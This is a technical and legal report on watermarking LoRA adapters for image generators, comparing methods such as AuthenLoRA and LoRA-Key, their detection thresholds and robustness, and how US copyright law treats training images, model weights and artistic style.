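# Protecting copyright in fine-tuned image-generation models: watermarks, copyright law and platform rules

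## Style adapters, watermarks and what copyright protects

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description into a picture. Some large ones are free to download, and people have been adapting them to particular styles, characters and objects since the first of these, Stable Diffusion, appeared in 2022. Most train an adapter, a small file that changes the pictures the large model (the base model) produces. People share adapters on hosting platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face, and some makers charge for theirs.

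Adapter makers want to stop others from copying and reselling their files. Source artists, whose pictures were used in the training, want to stop adapters from reproducing or imitating their work. Both groups can use copyright law, platform rules and watermarks, which are hidden signals that help show where a file or an image came from.

### How an adapter changes a base model

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Its developers taught it to do this by adding noise to captioned pictures and training a neural network to estimate the noise. The network's weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices, hold what it learned. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of pictures, so that the weights shift towards, say, one illustrator's way of drawing.

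Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, and the result is a second model as big as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way while working on language models at Microsoft. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change. The adapted matrix is

W + αBA

where α sets the strength of the adapter. (Hu and colleagues divide α by the rank; people who work on image adapters often write it as a plain multiplier.) If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so adding them is simple, yet B and A together hold only r × (d + k) numbers. A 1024 × 1024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights. A rank-16 update to it has 16 × (1024 + 1024) = 32,768, one thirty-second as many.

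B contains only zeros when training starts, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The adapter's range is limited, because a rank-16 update can combine only 16 independent directions of change. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model needs few such directions, and on the language model GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

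Adapters spread in large part because their files are small. By using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customised GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, a hundred customised versions and the base model would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Users can switch between versions by subtracting one BA and adding another. They can also add several adapters at once, each with its own strength, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Key*, describe this as common practice among people who make images with adapters.

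Training an adapter takes few images. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026), a study of how to measure artistic style, trained adapters for eight artists on 52 to 120 images each. Every caption included a made-up trigger word, which a user can later type to call up the style. Training also takes little skill, since programs with graphical interfaces handle it.

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 231,252 models listed on Civitai as of 19 January 2025. Of these, 221,304 were adapters (LoRA files and a few related kinds), which do nothing without a base model. Makers had tagged about half of the models "character" and about a third "anime". Makers mostly do not disclose their training pictures, so an artist who suspects an adapter was trained on their work often has only its name and output as evidence.

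### Two claims on one file

Suppose someone trains an adapter on eighty of a working illustrator's drawings without permission, then sells it. A rival buys the adapter and resells it under another name. The maker has a complaint against the rival, but the illustrator has a complaint against both of them and may be able to use the adapter as evidence of infringement.

*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, calls the illustrator's interest "Data IP" and the maker's "Model IP", and sorts protection methods by which of the two they serve. Engineers who design watermarks for adapters tend to assume that the maker has rights in the adapter. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a trainer called Alice who assembles a dataset with a unique artistic style, trains an adapter on it and owns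 the copyright in the adapter. The scenario doesn't mention who drew the pictures in her dataset. It is also not safe to assume that Alice owns a copyright, because the central question in the Chinese case Douyin v. Yiruike was which legal right, if any, protects a trained image model.

An ownership watermark is legally risky for an adapter maker who may not have had the right to use the training images. If the watermark works, it shows that a rival's file came from the maker, but an illustrator whose work is in the dataset can use the same evidence to identify the maker and sue.

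The developer of the base model can also have a claim. Some developers release their weights under a licence that restricts commercial use, and a company that fine-tunes such a model and sells access to the result may breach that licence regardless of which pictures it trained on.

### Where a signal can sit

A source artist controls very little except the pictures, so the training images are the natural place for the artist's signal. The artist hides a faint pattern in each picture before publishing it. If someone trains an adapter on those pictures, the adapter may learn the pattern along with the style and reproduce it in new images, where the artist can look for it. This asks a lot of the pattern, which has to survive training as well as the usual resizing and compression. (Tools such as Glaze also alter an artist's pictures in advance, but their purpose is to make the style harder to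 learn.)

An adapter's maker can embed a signal in its weights. Some designs let the owner read the signal from the file, while others use a secret prompt that makes the model produce a telltale picture. A platform that holds the file can also find copies by computing a weight fingerprint, a short code derived from the weights. Fingerprinting needs no embedded signal. Methods that read the file don't work against a copyist who keeps it on a private server and sells only the pictures.

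In that situation, the signal has to be in the generated images. The simplest way is to stamp each picture after the model has made it, but anyone who runs the software can skip that step, as Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Stable Signature* about Stable Diffusion's own watermark. They instead built the mark into the generator by fine-tuning its decoder, the last stage, which turns a compressed representation into pixels. Every picture it produces then carries a fixed 48-bit message. The fine-tuning took about a minute on one graphics processor.

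A watermark in a base model protects that model better than it protects an adapter. Wang and colleagues point out that a copyist can remove an adapter from a marked base model and attach it to an unmarked one. Designers of adapter watermarks therefore try to write the mark into the adapter's own weights so that it appears in every picture the adapter helps to make.

A service's images can provide evidence of which model made them, even without a watermark. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) request many images from a suspect service using the same prompt, estimate how many independent ways the model could vary each image, and compare the spread of those estimates with the base model's. Their test was small, covering five adapters and five unrelated models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the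 method scored 0.855 for telling the base model and its adapters from unrelated models, and 1.000 for telling the unmodified base from its adapters. It provides narrower information than a watermark because it can link a service to a base model but cannot identify who made the adapter.

All of these are ways to show origin or ownership. California and the European Union require AI-disclosure marks, which show that AI made or altered an image but don't identify its owner.

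### How a detector decides

The detector for an ownership watermark is usually a neural network that outputs a string of bits for every image, marked or not. The owner therefore needs a rule for how closely the string must agree with the registered message to count as a match.

Take a 48-bit message. If the image carries no mark, each output bit should agree with the message half the time, as a coin toss would, and the average unmarked image matches in 24 places. The chance of at least t matches is the number of 48-bit strings that agree with the message in t or more places, divided by all 2⁴⁸ strings:

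P(at least t matches) = [C(48, t) + C(48, t + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

Here C(48, t) is the number of ways to choose which t bits agree. For t = 41, the sum is about 87.8 million strings out of 281 trillion, a chance of about 3.1 in 10 million. For t = 40, the chance is about 1.7 in a million. An owner who wants a false positive rate below one in a million therefore needs at least 41 matching bits, the same threshold that Fernandez and colleagues use.

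A false-match rate of one in a million is safe for a single disputed picture but can be too high for searching a platform. Across 10 million unmarked images, a threshold of 41 gives about 3 false matches against one registered message, and about 31,000 against 10,000 registered messages, one for each adapter maker or licensee. A higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more marked images. The last column below shows the share of marked images that still pass if the decoder reads each bit correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent.

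| Matching bits required | False matches in 10 million unmarked images, 1 message | The same, 10,000 messages | Marked images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17 | 165,000 | 95% |
| 41 | 3 | 31,000 | 90% |
| 44 | under 0.01 | 76 | 47% |
| 45 | under 0.001 | 7 | 28% |

A decoder with 90 per cent bit accuracy does reasonably well when one owner checks for one message, but poorly when a platform checks for ten thousand. Published bit accuracies are therefore hard to judge without knowing how many messages the system must tell apart.

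Stable Signature's watermark was easier to detect in unaltered images than in edited ones. With a threshold set for one false positive in a billion, the method recognised 99 per cent of unaltered images, 84 per cent after a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 65 per cent after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. Fernandez and colleagues also estimated that, among 100,000 users with separate messages, it would identify the right one for 98 per cent of unaltered images and 40 per cent after the combined edits. With three edited images from the same user, the chance of identifying that user at least once rises to close to 80 per cent.

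The formula for the false positive rate assumes that the bits decoded from an unmarked image are random and independent, like fair coin tosses. When Fernandez and colleagues first ran their decoder on unmarked images, the bits were correlated and leaned towards particular values, so they had to add a correction before the formula applied. Shi and colleagues write in *AuthenLoRA* that existing decoders often find messages in images that have none. Researchers usually calculate a rate as low as one in a million from the formula, because it would take many millions of unmarked images to observe even a handful of errors. A court or platform should see the decoder's results on a large set of unmarked images, preferably in the same style as the disputed ones, before it relies on the calculated rate.

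Even a reliable watermark match shows only that an image carries a certain message. Linking that message to a person requires a trustworthy record of who registered it and when.

### What a copyright claimant must show

To prove infringement in the United States, a claimant must show that the work is protected by copyright, that they own the rights in it, and that the defendant copied original expression from it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, takes this test from a 1991 Supreme Court decision and applies it to AI training. "Copying" here covers all the owner's exclusive rights, including distribution, public display and the making of adaptations. If the claimant proves all three elements, the defendant can still rely on a defence. The most important defence in these disputes is fair use, which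 permits some unlicensed uses.

A watermark helps mainly with the third. It may show that a picture came from a particular adapter, or that an adapter's maker trained it on particular drawings. It cannot give a file of weights copyright protection or show that the person who registered the message had the rights to what the file contains.

A source artist can often establish the first two points easily, because a finished drawing is a protected work and the artist owns it unless a contract or a job has passed the rights to someone else. Copying can happen at several stages. Whoever assembles a training set downloads and stores the pictures, and the U.S. Copyright Office thinks this clearly involves the right of reproduction, even if the trainer deletes the files afterwards.

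The weights are more contested. The Office believes they can contain a copy of a work if the model has memorised it closely enough to produce something substantially similar without being given that work as input. For example, when prompted with only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", an image model produced a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data. The Office reasons that people who copy such weights may infringe even if they had no part in the training. In Andersen v. Stability AI (2024), a federal court let a claim of this sort proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model. At that early stage, the court decided only that the artists' allegations were sufficient, but anyone who downloads adapters is in much the same position as that company.

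Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argued to the Office that the weights cannot hold the training pictures, because Stable Diffusion is a 4-gigabyte file and its training set was around 80,000 gigabytes. This is a good argument about base models, though it does not rule out that they memorised a few pictures, but it is much weaker for adapters. A rank-16 adapter covering a hundred matrices of 1024 × 1024 holds about 3.3 million numbers, or 6.5 megabytes at two bytes each. If its maker used a hundred pictures, that is 65 kilobytes per picture, roughly the size of a small compressed photograph. An adapter's size therefore does not rule out memorisation, and each adapter needs testing to find out whether it has memorised anything.

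The outputs raise the question of style. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself or techniques and methods. In principle, style as such is also unprotected, so an artist who was the first to paint in flat colours with heavy outlines cannot stop others from doing the same. The legal scholar Buccafusco (2025), however, finds in *Copyrighting Style* that the federal courts that have considered the matter are equally split on whether copyright protects an artist's style, and argues that style is both idea and expression. The U.S. Copyright Office does not treat style as a separately protected element, but it accepts that imitating a "style" sometimes copies protected parts of a particular work. It has not asked Congress to change the rule. The law firm Schwabe, summarising the Office's 2024 report on digital replicas (realistic AI imitations of a person's voice or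 appearance), lists among the report's conclusions that a new law on replicas should leave out artistic style.

Shared adapters can reproduce both unprotected styles and protected expression. *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs* (2026) used 18 public adapters from Hugging Face. Several were named after styles that nobody owns, such as watercolour, gouache, mosaic and cubist art. One was called "Ghibli", after the Japanese animation studio. If someone uses such an adapter to make a new landscape with the studio's general look, the studio has a weak claim over the picture. Its claim is far stronger if the adapter draws one of its characters or something close to an actual frame of a film, because characters and frames are expression. The popularity of the "character" tag on Civitai suggests that adapters are often used to copy characters, although many of the tagged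 characters may be their makers' own inventions.

An artist whose style alone has been imitated may still have a claim over the copies of their work made for training. The imitation can affect that claim because one factor in fair use is harm to the market for the original. The Copyright Office takes the view that large numbers of pictures in an artist's style may cause such harm, even when none of them is substantially similar to any single work.

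## AuthenLoRA: training the watermark together with the style

AuthenLoRA, released in November 2025, is a method for training an image adapter so that every picture it helps to make carries a hidden 48-bit message. The adapter's maker trains the message and the style into one file at the same time. Much of the technique comes from AquaLoRA, a 2024 system for watermarking complete models. Both systems put the mark in the part of the generator that a copyist would lose the most by replacing.

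### Why the watermark moved into the U-Net

Stable Diffusion removes noise with a neural network called the U-Net, which works on a compressed version of the picture, the latent. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels. Before AquaLoRA, designers had put watermarks in the decoder, as Stable Signature does, or in the random starting noise. Those designs suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but they give little protection to a downloadable model, because whoever downloads it can use a different decoder and different starting noise.

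Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *AquaLoRA* that someone who copies a model can replace its decoder with almost no change to the pictures. They tried four alternative decoders, and the scores were between 0.013 and 0.033 on DreamSim, a measure of perceived difference on which 0 means none. The copyist would lose much more by replacing the U-Net, which holds the style or character that made the model worth copying.

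They therefore trained an adapter that carries only a message and merged it into the U-Nets of 25 customised models from Civitai. Their decoder recovered 94.8 per cent of the bits on average, and 90.3 per cent after distortions such as blurring, compression and cropping. When they tried to remove the watermark from one model by training it further on ordinary photographs, both the watermark and the model's own style faded.

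### Secret words that identify a file

AquaLoRA protects a complete model, but adapters are distributed separately. *LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) watermarks the adapter itself. It trains the adapter so that a meaningless trigger word in the prompt makes the model draw a simple cartoon character, regardless of the rest of the prompt. An owner who suspects a service of using a stolen adapter can enter the word and check for the cartoon.

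People often combine adapters, which can stop a watermark's trigger from working. Lv and colleagues therefore trained LoRAGuard's watermark alongside other adapters, three at a time, and it still worked almost every time when they added six. Users also sometimes subtract an adapter from a model to suppress something the model has learned, which reverses the sign of every weight change and disables an ordinary trigger. To handle this, LoRAGuard has a second trigger that works only after subtraction.

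The reported success rates on Stable Diffusion are 97 to 100 per cent, but they come from a user study of 36 generated images, so 97 per cent means 35 out of 36. A bigger limitation is that the owner must be able to send prompts to the suspect model. If the copyist sells only finished pictures, they carry no mark because nobody has typed the secret word.

The trigger word is also hard to keep secret. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which proposes a way to verify ownership without triggers, explains that designers favour rare words and odd patterns because these survive further training better, but they are also easier to notice. An owner who demonstrates the trigger to a platform also reveals it to that platform.

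### Building the encoder and decoder

Shi and colleagues wanted a mark in every ordinary picture. Their method begins, like AquaLoRA, with two networks that have nothing to do with any particular style. An encoder turns a 48-bit message into a faint pattern in the shape of a latent, and a watermark decoder reads the message back from a finished picture. (This decoder is separate from the one that turns latents into pixels.)

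AuthenLoRA trains the watermark encoder and decoder together on 10,000 photographs. The training program compresses each photograph into its latent, adds the watermark pattern, converts the result back into pixels, distorts it, and runs the watermark decoder on the distorted copy. When the decoder gets bits wrong, the program adjusts both networks. Other penalties keep the pattern faint, including a new one against the patches of saturated colour that AquaLoRA's penalties did not prevent.

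During the last ten of fifty passes through the photographs, the program leaves about a fifth of the pictures unmarked. The correct output for these is a string of 48 zeros. This training on clean images is supposed to reduce false detections.

The pattern depends only on the message, so pictures with the same message contain the same pattern. This makes the pattern easier for the U-Net to learn. Feng and colleagues, whose system shares this property, acknowledge that it is also a weakness, since someone with enough pictures might be able to estimate the pattern.

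### Learning the style and the mark at once

The encoder stays with the maker, so the adapter has to learn to produce the pattern without it. For each training picture, the program takes the latent z and makes a marked copy by adding the pattern Δz for a random message. It adds the same noise ε to both. The base model, without the adapter, estimates the noise in the clean copy, and the adapted model estimates the noise in the marked copy. The watermark loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared difference between the two estimates:

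L_wm = ‖ε̂_marked − ε̂_clean‖²

It may seem odd that agreeing with an unmarked model should produce a watermark. But a diffusion model makes its picture by subtracting the noise that it estimates, and the two noisy copies differ only by the pattern. If both models estimate the same noise, the adapted model has not treated the pattern as noise, and the pattern remains after the subtraction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, give the algebra for a later system that uses the same kind of loss. If ẑ is the latent that remains after a model has subtracted its noise estimate, then

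ẑ_marked − ẑ_clean = Δz − c(ε̂_marked − ε̂_clean)

where c depends on how much noise there was. As the loss approaches zero, the last term disappears and the difference between the two results is the pattern.

The style loss is the usual one for diffusion models, except that the program calculates it on marked pictures. It compares the adapted model's estimate with the noise that the program really added:

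L_style = ‖ε̂_marked − ε‖²

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, which conflict because an adapter learns a style by departing from the base model's estimates, while the watermark loss pulls it back towards them. Shi and colleagues therefore start training with only the watermark loss. Once the decoder has read more than 75 per cent of the bits correctly in three consecutive checks, they gradually raise the weight of the style loss until the two losses have equal weight.

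Style adapters usually alter the U-Net's transformer blocks, which handle a picture's overall content. AuthenLoRA also alters the residual blocks, which are more sensitive to texture, and this raised bit accuracy from 93.7 to 98.7 per cent. An adapter restricted to the attention layers, a subset of the transformer blocks, reached only 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

### Changing the message without retraining

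A maker who licenses an adapter to a hundred customers may want a different message in each copy, and training a hundred adapters would be expensive. AuthenLoRA avoids this by placing a third matrix between the two that make up an ordinary adapter:

ΔW = A × S × B

(The letters are the reverse of those in the original LoRA paper: here A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns.) S is an r × r matrix with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. If the diagonal entries are s₁ to s_r, the product is

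ΔW = s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + … + s_r a_r b_r

where a₁ is the first column of A, b₁ is the first row of B, and so on. The adapter is a sum of r simple changes, and S sets the strength of each one.

The idea comes from AquaLoRA, in which Feng and colleagues start with a diagonal of ones and add a separate list of r numbers for each message bit that equals 1. In AuthenLoRA, a small network called the mapper calculates the diagonal from the message. Training uses random messages throughout, so A and B learn to work with any message. To prepare a copy for a new customer, the maker runs the mapper on that customer's message and multiplies the resulting S into B, with no further training.

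If each licensee has a separate copy, the message in a picture can identify the licensee whose copy made it. On a site where everyone downloads the same file, the message can identify only the adapter. It doesn't record whose pictures the maker used for training, so a source artist can't use it alone to find out whether theirs were included.

### How well the mark survived

Shi and colleagues trained four adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5: an anime character, a realistic portrait, a pixel-art style and a clothing design. Their datasets contained roughly 1,500 to 2,000 images, which is a lot for an adapter. Lv and colleagues used about ten images for each of theirs. The results therefore don't show how well the method works for a maker with eighty drawings.

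The decoder recovered 98.9 per cent of the bits from unaltered pictures, and every picture passed the detection threshold of 41 matching bits out of 48. Averaged over eight kinds of distortion, bit accuracy was 95.3 per cent and the true positive rate was 96.2 per cent. Results were somewhat lower in a later retest by Wang and colleagues, with 94 to 95 per cent of bits correct and 91 to 93 per cent of unaltered pictures recognised.

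The watermark survives two of the distortions less often than average. Both add a little noise to a picture and have an unmarked Stable Diffusion model clean it up, which redraws fine detail. The table shows the share of marked pictures that still passed.

| Treatment of the picture | AuthenLoRA | AquaLoRA | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Cropping | 93.3% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
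| JPEG compression | 100% | 89.6% | 46.0% |
| Redrawing with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.6% | 68.6% | 0% |
| Redrawing with Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 78.2% | 48.5% | 0% |

AuthenLoRA did far better than Stable Signature against redrawing, but the last figure for the clothing adapter was only 66.6 per cent. An owner with several pictures from the same source could still expect to recognise some of them.

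Training the watermark and style together helps slightly with ordinary adapters, the most common case, and much more in difficult cases. Shi and colleagues compared AuthenLoRA with a style adapter and a watermark adapter that they trained separately and used together. For ordinary adapters, joint training raised bit accuracy from 96.1 to 98.9 per cent, and every picture passed the threshold either way. For LoHa, a variant that builds its weight changes differently, joint training raised detection from 45 to 99 per cent. It also helped with pixel art, where every AuthenLoRA picture passed the threshold, compared with 65.6 per cent for AquaLoRA, whose watermark was merged into the model along with a pixel-art adapter.

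The watermark appears to reduce picture quality only modestly. On FID, a measure of how far a set of generated pictures is from the training set (lower is better), AuthenLoRA scored 68.3 and an unmarked style adapter 69.0. This difference means little with only 500 pictures per adapter. The watermark pattern is stronger than in methods that add one to a finished picture, and Shi and colleagues list its relative visibility as a limitation.

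They then modified the adapters in ways that a copyist, or an ordinary user, might:

- **Merging.** With five style adapters from Civitai added, bit accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. With five adapters of random numbers, it stayed above 97 per cent.
- **Pruning.** After they set the smallest 70 per cent of the weights to zero, bit accuracy was 95 per cent and every picture passed. Heavier pruning quickly ruined the style.
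- **Quantisation.** Storing the weights less precisely, down to four bits each, made almost no difference.

The watermark also survived a change of base model. On six models with different looks, 98 to 100 per cent of pictures passed, though all six share the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues kept the adapter's strength at 1.0. Users often lower it, especially when they combine several adapters, and that weakens the mark along with the style. The three modifications also don't include further training, which eventually destroyed AquaLoRA's mark.

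They also don't include merging two copies of the same adapter that carry different messages. Feng and colleagues tried this with AquaLoRA by averaging two marked models. The bits on which the two messages agreed survived, and the rest came out at random. Two random 48-bit messages agree in about 24 places, and about 12 of the other 24 would match by chance, so the averaged model would match each message in about 36 places, below the threshold of 41. The 24 surviving bits still provide some evidence, and some codes are designed to identify colluders from such bits, but a plain list of random customer messages is not one of those codes.

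### How small a marked adapter can be

AuthenLoRA's best results come from very large adapters. Shi and colleagues used rank 320 to match AquaLoRA, and the resulting adapter file was 413 megabytes. They then tried smaller ranks, measuring the watermark in unaltered pictures.

| Rank | File size | Bit accuracy | Marked pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 413 MB | 98.9% | 100% |
| 160 | 207 MB | 97.9% | 100% |
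| 80 | 103 MB | 95.9% | 100% |
| 64 | 83 MB | 94.8% | 100% |
| 32 | 41 MB | 58.3% | 0% |

Accuracy falls gradually as the rank is lowered to 64, then drops sharply below that. At rank 32, the decoder gets about 28 of the 48 bits right, compared with 24 by guessing. A maker who usually works at rank 16 or 32 would therefore have to at least double the rank to use AuthenLoRA with a 48-bit message.

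The size of S may explain the collapse. At rank 32 its diagonal has 32 entries, which have to represent 48 independent bits. Feng and colleagues got their best results when the lists of numbers for different bits were at right angles to one another, and that is impossible for 48 lists of 32 numbers. AuthenLoRA's mapper doesn't have to follow this arrangement, so the explanation is uncertain. A shorter message at rank 32 would be a good test of it, but the published tests of message length go the other way, to 80 and 100 bits. (At rank 320 those longer messages worked, with bit accuracies of 90.7 and 88.4 per cent after distortions.)

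Rank 64 leaves a smaller margin for error than it appears to in the table. A bit accuracy of 94.8 per cent is about 45.5 bits out of 48, well above a threshold of 41. But a platform that checks each picture against thousands of registered messages might need a threshold of 44 or 45, and distortions would lower the accuracy further. At rank 320, distortions lowered it by 3.6 percentage points on average.

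Larger files also weaken any argument that an adapter is too small to contain copies of its training pictures. An 83-megabyte adapter trained on a hundred pictures has about 830 kilobytes per picture.

### The false-positive comparison

Shi and colleagues ran several decoders on 500 marked and 500 unmarked pictures in each of their four styles to check whether training on clean images reduces false detections. AuthenLoRA detected a watermark in 1.15 per cent of the unmarked pictures (23 out of 2,000). Stable Signature, AquaLoRA and the older RivaGAN detected a watermark in 100 per cent of them, as did AuthenLoRA without the training on clean images.

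These figures depend on an unusual definition. The test counts any decoded message as a detection unless it is all zeros or all ones. On an unmarked picture, a conventional decoder still outputs a more or less random string of bits. The chance that 48 random bits are all the same is about 1 in 140 trillion, so the rule almost guarantees the rivals' 100 per cent.

Their designers did not intend this use. Feng and colleagues count a detection only if the string matches one fixed message closely enough, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of one in a million. The same decoder output can therefore give a false positive rate of 100 per cent under one definition and near one in a million under the other.

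AuthenLoRA's decoder can usually identify a picture as unwatermarked even when nobody knows which message to look for. This would help a platform that screens uploads before checking them against a register. But at a false-positive rate of 1.15 per cent, a million unmarked uploads would still produce 11,500 false alarms, so the platform would need to check the register before acting on any flagged picture.

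Training on clean images also has a side effect. Shi and colleagues set their threshold with the usual coin-toss formula, but they trained their decoder to output zeros for unmarked pictures. This is harmless for a typical message with about 24 ones, because a string of zeros matches it in only about 24 places. But if a message has seven or fewer ones, the zeros match it in at least 41 places, and an unmarked picture passes the threshold.

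Only about 3 in 10 million random messages have seven or fewer ones. But if a maker numbered customers 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, the first 254 would all have such messages, and almost any unmarked picture would appear to come from every one of them. Makers can avoid this by choosing messages at random and rejecting those with few ones.

### Joining the watermark to access control

In 2026, four of AuthenLoRA's five authors published *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, which extends the approach to services that sell image generation online. The service writes the final prompt. For a subscriber, it adds a trigger word and twelve special words in front of the user's description. Each special word stands for four bits, so the twelve together encode a 48-bit user number, which the model hides in a clear picture. For a trial user, the service adds only the trigger word, and the model produces a blurred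 preview. A description with no added words produces a black image.

As before, Shi and colleagues train the U-Net to leave the right pattern in the picture, but the message now comes from the words in the prompt instead of a matrix in the adapter. A separate small network reads the arrangement of the words and controls the decoder that produces the pixels. In undistorted pictures, 97.9 per cent of bits were correct and 99 per cent of pictures reached the threshold of 41. After distortions, the figures were 90.1 and 82.3 per cent.

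They also tried to get around the restrictions. Four image-restoration programs left the previews visibly blurred. Bypassing the added control modules blurred all the pictures, including those that should have been clear, because the rest of the decoder had adapted to working with the modules.

This protects a business that keeps its model private, and an adapter maker could use such a service to rent out a style without releasing the file. The method would be hard to apply to adapters that people download. The special words contain their bits in plain text, so anyone who could write the full prompt could put another user's number into a picture. The access control is also in the decoder, which Feng and colleagues found a copyist could replace with hardly any loss of quality. Shi and colleagues suggest building this control into the U-Net in future work.

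## LoRA-Key: one ownership mark for all of a creator's adapters

A creator who uses AuthenLoRA has to retrain the watermark with every new style. With LoRA-Key, which Wang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, the creator trains the watermark only once, as a separate adapter that carries a 48-bit message but no style. The creator adds this adapter to each style adapter before release. Pictures made with any of the creator's adapters should then contain the same message.

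Reading the message requires a decoder, which the maker keeps private. Copyists therefore can't check whether they have removed the mark, but nobody else can check the maker's accusations either.

### Training a watermark without a style

Wang and colleagues first train a watermark encoder and decoder on 10,000 photographs, much as in AuthenLoRA, but their decoder checks for the watermark pattern in a latent instead of directly in the pixels. The base model's own compression network turns the picture back into this latent.

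The watermark adapter then learns to produce the pattern without the encoder, using the same kind of watermark loss as AuthenLoRA. Training uses 3,000 prompts from a public collection and none of the styles the maker will later release.

An adapter trained this way could damage the pictures, for example by distorting outlines or textures if it ties the pattern to them. Wang and colleagues measure this damage with DINOv2, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The semantic loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the lists for the original and marked pictures, so it is zero when the two lists point in the same direction.

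AuthenLoRA handles competing aims by adding its losses together. LoRA-Key corrects the gradient instead. The gradient of a loss has one number for each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. If g_w is the gradient of the watermark loss and g_s the gradient of the semantic loss, LoRA-Key calculates

q = (g_w · g_s) / (g_s · g_s)

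g_new = g_w − q g_s

and follows g_new. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. (The real formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The subtraction removes the part of g_w that lies along g_s, so the new gradient is at right angles to g_s.

Take a model with only two weights, where g_w = (3, 1) and g_s = (−1, 1). Then g_w · g_s = −2 and g_s · g_s = 2, so q = −1 and

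g_new = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2)

With a step size of 0.1, an ordinary watermark step would lower the watermark loss by about 1.0 and raise the semantic loss by about 0.2. The corrected step would lower the watermark loss by about 0.8 and leave the semantic loss roughly unchanged.

The correction is exact only for very small steps. It also removes the shared part of the two gradients when they agree. If g_s were (1, −1), then q would be 1 and g_new would again be (2, 2), even though the ordinary step would have reduced both losses. Training never follows the semantic gradient, so the correction limits further damage without repairing what earlier steps caused.

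To show that the correction matters, Wang and colleagues compare the directions of weight changes in different adapters. The cosine similarities are close to 1 without the correction, meaning the changes overlap heavily, and close to 0 with it. Sample pictures made without the correction also look noisier and less faithful to the style, but the paper gives no quality scores for that version.

### Adding the watermark to a style

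Before release, the maker adds the two adapters to get the weights

W + αB_sA_s + γB_kA_k

where s marks the style adapter, k marks the watermark adapter, and α and γ set their strengths. The maker has to combine them into one file, because a copyist could simply leave out a separate watermark file.

Adding the watermark makes the file larger. The watermark adapter has rank 64, so combining it with a rank-16 style adapter gives a rank of up to 80. If both adapters change the same matrices, an exact combined file is five times as large as the style adapter's. But the style adapter itself can be small. AuthenLoRA's watermark collapsed at rank 32, but when Wang and colleagues added theirs to a rank-32 adapter, the decoder read 95.2 per cent of the bits correctly and recognised 99 per cent of the pictures.

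The watermark adapter changes only the attention layers of the U-Net. It is a little surprising that this works, because Shi and colleagues got just 57 per cent bit accuracy when they restricted AuthenLoRA to those layers. LoRA-Key's adapter probably succeeds because it has to learn only one fixed message, while AuthenLoRA's has to learn a style and work with any message.

### How the mark performed

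Wang and colleagues trained style adapters and subject adapters (such as one for a particular dog) on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and sampled 3,000 prompts for each. They set the detection threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million, calculating that rate from the coin-toss formula rather than measuring it on unmarked pictures. The distortions were shrinking, blurring, noise, compression, sharpening, and changes to brightness, contrast and saturation.

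The LoRA-Key paper also retested AuthenLoRA and tried LoRA-Key on two other base models: SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, and PixArt-α, which uses a transformer in place of the U-Net.

| Method and test | Bit accuracy | Bit accuracy after distortions | Pictures recognised | Recognised after distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Key, style adapters | 99.96% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
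| LoRA-Key, subject adapters | 98.2% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| AuthenLoRA, style adapters | 94.9% | 91.0% | 93% | 81% |
| AuthenLoRA, subject adapters | 94.3% | 92.2% | 91% | 84% |
| LoRA-Key on SDXL | 96.3% | 91.9% | 100% | 87% |
| LoRA-Key on PixArt-α | 99.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |

LoRA-Key also reduced image quality less than AuthenLoRA did. For style adapters, FID rose from 18.1 without a watermark to 20.6 with LoRA-Key and 28.9 with AuthenLoRA. For subject adapters, the scores were closer, at 17.5, 18.7 and 19.9 in the same order.

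The mark remained readable when the style adapter came from someone else. On six public adapters from sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face, average bit accuracy was 96.1 per cent, and 94.5 per cent after distortions. Accuracy was highest for architecture, at 97.9 per cent, and lowest for clothing, at 93.9 per cent. As the number of combined adapters rose from one to five, bit accuracy fell gradually from 98.2 to 94.4 per cent, and the decoder still recognised more than 96 per cent of distorted pictures.

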